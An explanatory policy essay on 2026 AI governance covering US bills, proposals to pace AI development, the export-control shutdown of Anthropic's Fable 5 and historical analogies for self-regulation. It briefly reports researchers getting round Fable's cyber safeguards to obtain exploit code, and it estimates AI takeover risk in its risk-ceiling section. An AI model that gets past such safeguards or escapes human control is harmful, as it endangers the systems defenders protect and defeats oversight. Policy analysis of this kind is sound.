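The most important proposals in the United States changed a good deal during 2026. On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

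In July its rules on audits and transparency reports became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached a vote of the full House.

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two more proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

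| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | Who decides on its release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | A government agency or authorised private testers | The developer, unless the government blocks it |
| OpenAI, June | CAISI | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | A new regulator | The developer, unless the government blocks it |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | A new regulator | The developer, unless the government blocks it |
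| MONITOR Act | A new regulator | The regulator, which must approve every release |

The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, is the only one of the three bills with full licensing, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If a regulator is slow or undecided, the model would stay in the laboratory under the MONITOR Act but go on sale under a blocking power. All three bills were still proposals on 4 December, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse.

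The British government has not introduced a bill of this kind. In September more than 70 members of Parliament asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At the November hearing, Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. They overlap with much of what the committee had recommended, but he did not say who would have the legal power to stop a release.

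### From testing models to slowing them

Release tests don't limit how fast a laboratory moves between tests. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison. Amodei was among the signatories.

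*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the signers wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one became necessary, but were not asking for an immediate slowdown. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed the complaints that followed: the big companies wanted rules to suit themselves, the letter was for show, it was naive about China, and the laboratories could simply stop.

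The signatures are good evidence that people who had seen unreleased models were worried, but weaker evidence of what the companies would give up. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and a request for tools does not oblige anyone to use them. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further, saying he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the laboratories had shared safety standards (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

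Amodei's September essay turned the idea into three steps. First, each laboratory would follow Anthropic in hosting outside evaluators, as some banks host government supervisors. Second, laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

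Amodei had opposed a pause in 2023 because he thought nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act independently, so studying them would have revealed little about how to control stronger ones. He thought current models were far more instructive, and that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

### Four ways to limit speed

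The AI Futures Project published its proposals about a week after the letter. The project would start with the limit that is easiest to enforce and move towards limits that work better but take more preparation.

The government could impose a pause that forbids any improvement in the most advanced models, including those that laboratories use only internally. The simplest way to enforce this is to require laboratories to use all their working compute to serve customers. Laboratories could still stockpile training data for when the pause ends, and their engineers could find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group sees a pause as a stopgap until the government can manage finer controls.

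**Minimum shares of compute.** A laboratory would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. In Gan's model, laboratories that had to spend more on safety put everything else into capability research, and the minimum for customers would prevent that.

A laboratory could get round the customer minimum by selling its model to a friendly company that used it to produce training data and sold the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid laboratories to buy AI-generated data or to train on what customers do. A laboratory could also get round the safety minimum by labelling capability research as safety research, because much research improves both and an inspector could rarely separate the two. The group would therefore make laboratories publish the results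 of their safety research and most of its code, so that a laboratory that mislabelled capability research would be funding work that also benefited its competitors.

Researchers may avoid testing safety methods on a laboratory's best systems if publishing the results would reveal how those systems work. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once auditors had learned which details a laboratory could withhold.

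These minimums also limit the share of compute rather than the amount, much as arXiv limited papers per person. If a laboratory increases its number of chips tenfold, 5 percent of its new total equals half of its old total. An ordering body would have to lower the permitted share as the laboratory grew, or limit the amount instead.

**Older models for AI research.** Laboratories could use an AI model to help develop new AI only if that model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI progresses, the more this rule would slow research. If models double in usefulness for research every 18 months, a nine-month-old model is about 70 percent as useful as the newest one, but if they double every three months, it is only one-eighth as useful. Someone who doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development can therefore accept the rule without expecting it to slow research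 much. The rule would also tend to give the public access to new models before laboratories could use them for their own research.

Auditors would have to decide what counts as help from a model. An engineer might ask the newest model for advice and call it product testing, or a laboratory might retrain an old model so heavily that it was effectively a new one. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if laboratories abused them.

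**A monthly ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each laboratory's work in the coming month would lead to an irreversible disaster. The government would then forbid work whose estimated risk exceeded a set limit. The group considers this the best of the four options if done well because, unlike a limit on compute, it would let a laboratory go faster by becoming safer, for example by choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor or by switching off a model that its staff had caught misbehaving.

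### Where 1 percent a month comes from

The AI Futures Project's illustrative figure for the ceiling is roughly 1 percent per laboratory per month. In its example, which uses the figures Gan borrowed, 18 months of full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover. Good regulation could lower that chance to 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

Three laboratories working for 18 months make 54 laboratory-months. If each of these carries the same independent risk *m*, the chance of getting through all of them safely is (1 − *m*)^54. For a total risk of 40 percent, that chance must be 60 percent, so

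*m* = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.0094,

or about 0.94 percent. The same calculation for the full-speed race gives about 2.5 percent.

But the 18-month figure assumes a full-speed race, and regulation is meant to lengthen that period. The group thinks the United States could slow down alone for about a year before China caught up. If the period grew to 30 months and every laboratory stayed at the ceiling, the total risk would be well above 40 percent. More laboratories would also raise the total risk.

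| Laboratories and length of the period | Total risk at 1% a month | Monthly ceiling for a total of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 laboratories, 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 3 laboratories, 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 6 laboratories, 18 months | 66% | 0.47% |

A monthly ceiling therefore needs a total budget, which the government divides among the laboratories and adjusts as the forecast changes. The group expects the risk to be lower early in the period, so a real ceiling would change over time.

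Even 1 percent is extremely high by the standards of other industries. The FAA requires that a catastrophic failure be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the FAA's limit. The risk that the AI Futures Project describes is also the possible end of human control rather than the loss of one aircraft. The project still thinks laboratories would find 1 percent very hard to achieve.

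### Can anyone measure the risk?

A serious objection to a risk ceiling is that nobody can check the estimates against results. A laboratory that ran a 2 percent risk of disaster each month, twice the limit, would still have a 78 percent chance of getting through a year without one. Aviation regulators can use decades of data on parts and crashes, while an AI assessor has only expert judgement, tests and small accidents to go on.

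An estimate that nobody can check is easy to influence. Laboratories would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could press for a higher one to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project proposes averaging several assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every laboratory, so that no laboratory could choose the most lenient assessor. Averaging would not correct an error that all the assessors shared. The group admits that a compute limit is safer under a corrupt or incompetent government, because outsiders can more easily see whether a laboratory has broken it.

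### Who would gain from a slower race

Licences and speed limits can also protect the companies that are already ahead. An evaluation that costs $10 million is a small expense for a laboratory with $10 billion in revenue and ruinous for one with $20 million. Limiting the rules to the most capable models spares most small companies, but the next serious challenger would have to pay the full cost just as it caught up.

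Speed limits raise the same worry. A pause preserves the current ranking of laboratories. If every laboratory may use the same percentage of its chips for capability research, one with four times as many chips as its rival can do four times as much. A newcomer has no nine-month-old model of its own to help with research and would have to rent one from a competitor. An ordering body could reduce these advantages by funding evaluations through a levy on large laboratories and by giving smaller ones a larger research allowance. However, the larger allowance would bring more laboratories near the frontier, which would increase the shared hazard.

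### What a delay costs

Slower progress postpones any benefits from later models. Amodei, who now favours pacing, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a year's delay postponed cures that would have saved 8 million people, one-thousandth of the world's population would die as a result. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points.

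That threshold looks easy to pass for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's estimates. A critic can reply that the estimates are guesses, that loss of control might leave most people alive, and that a delay might not lower the risk, or might even raise it if the laboratories rushed ahead as soon as it ended. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much progress safety researchers would make with an extra year. Gan's results depend on the same quantity, which has not been measured.

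Pacing would at least leave existing models available, and a rule that reserved 70 percent of compute for customers might make them cheaper and easier to get. The loss would be the discoveries that require stronger models.

Critics' other major objection is that China could catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that American laboratories are four to eight months ahead, but that Chinese laboratories would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, because they partly rely on American progress. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models and use American methods. The United States could slow down, improve its security against theft, and speed up again if China came close. That plan requires American officials to know how close China is and to react within months.

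### Rules before capacity, or capacity before rules

A government can also regulate too soon. Amodei wrote in his June essay that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers from AI but could not say what form they would take or how to test for them. Detailed rules written then might have produced paperwork while missing the real risks. The company therefore supported laws that required laboratories to disclose their safety procedures, so that later rules could be based on evidence. By June 2026, Amodei thought the danger from AI-enabled cyberattacks was clear enough to justify binding rules, but he still warned against writing rules for the most extreme dangers before their form was clear.

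"Radical optionality" takes this caution further. Its supporters want governments to restrict AI development as little as possible for now, but to spend heavily on expert staff, information and emergency plans so that they can act quickly later. In *Preparing for Launch* (2025), Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Tim Hwang of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, offered a related alternative to slowing down. They wanted the government to speed up the development of defences and scientific tools that companies have too little reason to build. A vaccine platform or a more secure operating system would be useful however fast AI advanced, and neither would delay a useful model.

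Both ideas avoid the harm of a bad early rule, and both assume that enough time remains. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start on software flaws, but most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched months later. If defences improve more slowly than AI, more funding may not close the gap. The AI Futures Project adds that a government waiting for an obvious danger sign may pass it before everyone agrees it has appeared. Its members disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now, and their median forecasts for AI that can fully automate programming range from 2027 to 2030.

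They do agree on starting with a trial, in which laboratories would devote 5 to 20 percent of their compute to published safety research and auditors would learn how to check it. Supporters of building capacity first could accept most of this, since it trains the people a government would need in an emergency. The remaining dispute is whether legislators should also grant in advance the power to stop a laboratory, perhaps with an expiry date. A government that had the experts but not the power would have to ask Congress for it during the emergency, and by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of that summer's eleven AI bills.

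## Judging a working system: US control of AI releases in 2026

The US government began to control AI releases without waiting for Congress. Between May and August 2026, it put together a system from testing agreements, an executive order, export law and private requests to companies. It used this system to take one frontier model away from its users and delay the launch of another, although the White House has never published the system's main rules.

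### From testing agreements to an executive order

In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their most powerful models. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first to beat China. But on 21 May President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

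He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to devise classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

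### Eighteen days of export controls

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted defenders in Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times (2026), he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'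 nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

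### A request to OpenAI and a secret framework

Also on 26 June, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 available to only about 20 companies. The government had approved each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* is vaguer about the government's role. It says that OpenAI limited the preview at the government's request and had "shared" the companies' participation with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

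The executive order had set a deadline of 1 August for a voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House confirmed that the framework was finished but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials met more than ten AI companies the next day. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that officials told the companies that open-weight models would be exempt for now and that only companies at the meeting would get the details.

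### What has changed since October

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. He had already ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests models, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

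Control of the office has also been moving towards the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the office's senior officials would go to work there, under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By 8 November, the office's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) added that the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

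### Legal authority

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, called the use of such a letter on AI models unprecedented. Export law was written for things that cross a border. But Tech Policy Press explains that when someone in Paris uses Fable, the model stays on its server and only access to its abilities crosses the border.

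Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting foreigners use Fable counts as an export. Under Commerce's rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to technology can be an export, but only if it reveals the technology itself, as handing over source code would. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its parameters or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. But the rules exempt compiled programs, even though a patient engineer can take them apart and imitate them.

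The letter also fit poorly with one of the rules it relied on. That rule covers military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. Commerce might have had a better basis for the letter if it had not withdrawn a rule in May 2025 that would have added model parameters to its list of controlled goods.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so a judge may never rule on whether they were lawful. Until a judge rules or Congress acts, the department can send a similar letter to another laboratory.

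### Trigger and evidence

The executive order covers models based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the threshold is classified. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, but outsiders cannot check the answer. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

The June directive followed Amazon's report rather than this trigger, since agencies still had seven weeks to design the tests. Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness. Anthropic later found that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the demonstration was weak evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous.

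Anthropic had much to gain from that conclusion, so an independent test would be better evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

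Both accounts could be true. CAISI may have tested the original safeguards only after Lutnick sent the letter, or he may have had another risk in mind. Publishing CAISI's findings could settle this, but in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without published evidence, people outside the government couldn't tell if an official had acted on a competitor's complaint without checking it.

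### Who decides, and by when

Under the executive order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered. But the commerce secretary restricted Fable, and Amazon had taken its concerns to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). As of early August, no single official was in charge. A company that wants a decision reversed may not know whom to persuade, though a well-connected one can try several officials.

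CAISI's staff have the most technical knowledge but the least authority. The agency had about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and some officials wanted to send the tests through the NSA instead. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the government nor the laboratories had to act on CAISI's findings. Moving CAISI's senior staff to the White House could give their advice more weight, but would also put them closer to officials who might want a particular answer.

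The order's 30-day limit applies to the period before a model's release to trusted partners, though many reports describe it as the period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last. If the government used all 30 days and the partner stage took 12, as it did for GPT-5.6, the public would wait six weeks for a finished model. The order also has no provision for tests that are unfinished after 30 days. The secret framework may cover both points. Lutnick's letter had no end date and applied "until further notice".

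### Equal treatment

Timing may explain why Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request. Fable was already on sale, whereas OpenAI had shown officials its plans before its launch. But timing doesn't explain why Commerce left other models alone. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could both identify the flaws in Amazon's report and write the same demonstration.

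The exemption for open-weight models is a larger gap. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes these as cheaper models, and those well behind the frontier may not need the same tests. But a letter from Lutnick cannot undo an open-weight release, so testing beforehand matters more than it does for an online service. The exemption also gives developers a reason to choose the less reversible kind of release, because they could avoid the review by publishing a model's parameters, though few would give up the revenue from a leading model to do so.

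### Publication and appeal

The government has good reason to keep some of the framework secret. If the exact test questions were public, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers could learn which abilities worried the government most. Publishing the deadlines, the name of the official who decides, and the way to contest a decision would create neither risk.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House cyber office later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it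 barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A British or Japanese agency that wants to test an American model therefore cannot know whether the developer is free to agree.

The executive order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Congress has also exempted decisions under the export-control statute from most ordinary judicial review, though courts can still hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute. In practice, Anthropic appealed by negotiating, and it got its models back after adding a filter and promising closer cooperation. A smaller company might not have survived the wait.

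### The case for acting without a statute

The system's greatest strength is speed. Lutnick restricted Fable three days after its release, far sooner than Congress could have passed a law. If Fable's safeguards had failed badly, attackers could have had a model that Anthropic described as better at exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

On 12 June, officials could not be sure whether Amazon had found a minor weakness or the first sign of a serious one. Shutting down an online model can be reversed, but the damage from an attack on a hospital or power company may not be. This is a reasonable argument for a shutdown of a few days while somebody checks, but a much weaker one for 18 days, because CAISI could have quickly tested Anthropic's claim that models already on the market could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

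The government also got useful commitments from Anthropic, which promised earlier access to its models and safeguards, help from its engineers with tests, and prompt warning of serious weaknesses. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the most detailed attack on the system, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

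### The case against it

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objects mainly to how much power the system gives one president. It imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democrats, or holding back a model that competes with one in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, so people had reason to wonder whether the June directive was partly a punishment. Clear rules and published evidence would have protected Anthropic and spared the government that suspicion.

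Members of both parties were uneasy at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview given to big companies. A company that has read the rules can design its tests and plan its launch around them, while a newcomer has to guess. If the newcomer's closed model is covered, it may not find out until it is ready to sell.

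Foreign users had the least protection. The shutdown weakened allies' cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When the government first let Mythos 5 return, Anthropic restored it only to organisations in the United States. A foreign hospital or bank that had relied on it to find security flaws received no notice and had no say in the decision.

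Sudden shutdowns also worry people who fear Chinese gains. RUSI warned that some users might turn to open-weight models, and those users may choose Chinese ones. OpenAI warned that such access controls keep the best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad. The harm to America's technical lead is probably smaller. A laboratory can continue its research and use a new model internally while the government tests it, so a six-week delay in release need not delay its research by six weeks. For the same reason, the system does little to slow the race.

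### When a request works as a licence

A government request has the same effect as a licensing rule if a company expects to lose more by refusing than by agreeing. Suppose a full launch would earn $10 million a day. Limiting it to a small preview for 12 days costs the company at most $120 million. If the company refuses and the government then shuts the model down for 18 days, it loses $180 million in sales and perhaps $220 million more from customers who leave for a more dependable supplier, a total of $400 million. Agreeing is cheaper if the company thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 30 percent (120/400).

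Before 12 June, a laboratory could reasonably have put that chance near zero, but two weeks later it no longer could. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer is the best evidence that the threat is real, because his bureau would carry it out.

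It does not show why OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company described the preview as a short-term step and the best way to reach a wider release, and said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". None of these statements mentions fear of a penalty. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is very likely, but OpenAI may also have shared the government's concern about cyberattacks, or wanted to stay on good terms with an important customer.

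Anthropic's position is similar. In his 26 June letter easing the restrictions on Mythos 5, Lutnick noted that the company had committed to work with the government on releases. The timing suggests that the commitments were made in exchange for the easing, but Anthropic presents them as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. It had already called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, although it wanted that power to be based on statute.

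### Signs to watch for

The system has had two public cases so far, and both ended within three weeks. Later cases should show more clearly how it works.

| What to watch | Sign that it is working | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The government finishes its tests within 30 days and gives a date for its decision | Finished models wait for months without a reason |
| Evidence | CAISSI publishes at least a summary, and outside testers get similar results | Officials restrict a model while equally capable ones stay on sale |
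| Equal treatment | Similar models face similar limits, whoever makes them | Companies out of favour wait longer than the president's allies |
| Refusal | A company that says no gets written reasons and a hearing | It loses an unrelated contract or receives another secret letter |
| Safety | Testers find serious faults and developers repair them before release | Attackers make heavy use of a model that passed, or of one that was exempt |

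A run of quick approvals could mean that the models are safe, that the tests are too easy, or that laboratories are keeping their riskiest models for internal use. The government could help outsiders tell these apart by publishing how many models it had tested, how many serious faults it had found and how many launches had changed as a result. Publishing these figures would not reveal the tests.

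## Choosing who runs the body

The US system of 2026 left companies unsure which official was in charge. The larger question is what kind of institution should administer the rules. The racers could do it themselves, or governments could give the job to a national regulator, an international authority or a single joint project. Any of these could be captured, meaning that it is made to serve those it is meant to govern, or those in power.

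| Who runs it | What its staff know | Whom it can bind | Who pays | Route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers | Most about the technology, less about each other's secrets | Members, for as long as they agree | The members | Members write rules that suit themselves |
| A national regulator | What companies disclose and inspectors find | Everyone in the country | Taxpayers or licence holders | Companies lobby and offer jobs, and politicians replace its leaders |
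| An international authority | What governments let inspectors see | States that join and stay | Member governments | Powerful states exempt themselves or block penalties |
| A single joint project | Everything about its own work, little about secret work elsewhere | Its own staff, and others only if governments forbid rival projects | Governments | Whoever controls the project controls the technology |

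### Gold miners who wrote their own rules

When the gold rush began in 1848, California had no mining law in force. The American military commander had abolished the Mexican rules that February, apparently before he heard about the gold, without replacing them. The federal government had recently given up leasing lead mines in the Midwest, where its agents had helped smelters avoid a 10 percent royalty. Congress considered taxing or leasing the goldfields but passed no mining law until 1866 (Clay and Wright 2012, *Gold Rush Legacy*).

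At first a miner had a right to little more than the hole he was digging, and he left a tool in it to show he was coming back. *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (McDowell 2012) describes these early claims as barely more than rights of use. As the camps filled up in 1849, miners began to hold meetings and write codes for each district.

Clay and Wright examined 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of a claim, 47 limited how many claims a miner could hold by occupying them, and 42 required miners to keep working their claims. Illness or a lack of water could excuse a miner from working. Otherwise, anyone could take over, or "jump", a claim that its holder had stopped working, and jumping was the most common way to get a claim.

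The economist John Umbeck, who pioneered research on these codes, saw them as contracts. He argued that as land became more crowded and valuable, miners gave up fighting over it and agreed to respect each other's exclusive claims. His account became a standard example of people creating secure property without a government.

Clay and Wright agree that the codes kept violence down, but they disagree that claims were secure. Miners were racing to find a few rich deposits, so most worked a claim only until they knew it was poor, then moved on. The codes therefore had to make abandoned ground easy to take over. Clay and Wright (2004) had already found in *Order Without Law* that the codes gave equal attention to the rights of claim jumpers and claim holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation.

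Holders accepted such weak rights partly because newcomers without claims could vote at the meetings. Clay and Wright report McDowell's explanation that a miner could easily picture himself as either a holder or a jumper, so he wanted rules that treated both fairly. Rule-breakers were also easy to catch, since anyone walking past could see whether a miner was at work.

The miners' rules also harmed people who had not voted on them. Eight of the 52 codes restricted foreign miners. When Congress finally legislated, it largely confirmed the miners' system, and the public gave up any large share of the gold.

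### Oil producers who could not agree

Cooperation can fail even when it would make the members much richer. Under American law, oil belongs to whoever pumps it. Because oil moves underground, a company that pumps quickly can drain oil from beneath its neighbour's land. Companies that share a field therefore drill too many wells and pump too fast. This lowers the natural pressure that pushes oil to the surface and leaves much of the oil permanently trapped.

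The remedy is unitisation, in which one company runs the whole field and all the owners share the costs and revenue. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, cite estimates from the 1940s that early unitisation could recover two to five times as much oil from some fields as unrestrained pumping. The owners of the Slaughter field in Texas could not agree on one operator and ended up with 28 separate operations. They drilled 427 wells, at about $360,000 each, along the boundaries between these operations to stop oil from crossing. Yet in 1975 only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's came from fields under a single operator.

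The main obstacle was dividing the revenue. The owners had to fix their shares permanently at the start, because once a single operator had rearranged the wells, nobody could tell whose land the oil came from. Each company had learned about its own part of the field by drilling there, and did not trust the others' figures. At the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay an agreement for nine years.

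Suppose two companies would together earn 100 from a field by competing and 150 by unitising. If each believes it would get 80 of the 100 by competing, each will refuse a share worth less than 80. Together they demand 160, so they can't agree, although an equal split would give each 75 and competition will give them an average of only 50. If each expected to earn 50 by competing, both would gain from any split that gave each more than 50.

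Agreement is much easier before anyone drills, because no company yet knows whether it has the best part of the field. Federal rules encouraged companies to unitise at that stage. Wyoming, where most of the land is federal, had a much higher share of unitised production than Oklahoma or Texas, which allowed unitisation only after companies had developed a field. Oklahoma let a 63 percent majority force the others to join, but Texas required everyone's consent.

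Libecap and Wiggins found that the companies that resisted private agreements also opposed laws to promote them. They attribute Texas's weak rules to the political influence of small companies that gained from separate production. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* accepts part of this explanation but argues that patterns of land ownership and differences between oil fields matter too.

AI laboratories that tried to agree on a common speed limit would have the same trouble deciding how much each should give up. Each knows things about its unreleased models that the others don't, and the leader will want a limit that preserves its lead. They may find it easier to agree on limits for a kind of model that none of them is close to building, before they know which laboratory the limit would hurt most.

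### Biologists who paused

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying this recombinant DNA might spread disease. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that gave them DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

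About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to end the pause and match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants, but private companies could choose whether to follow them. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as researchers gained experience and found less danger than they had feared. By the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

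Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause a promising line of research together. But the full pause lasted only seven months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and there was little money to be made from them yet. Compliance became harder once there was more to gain. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with certified material, but the public did not find out until months later.

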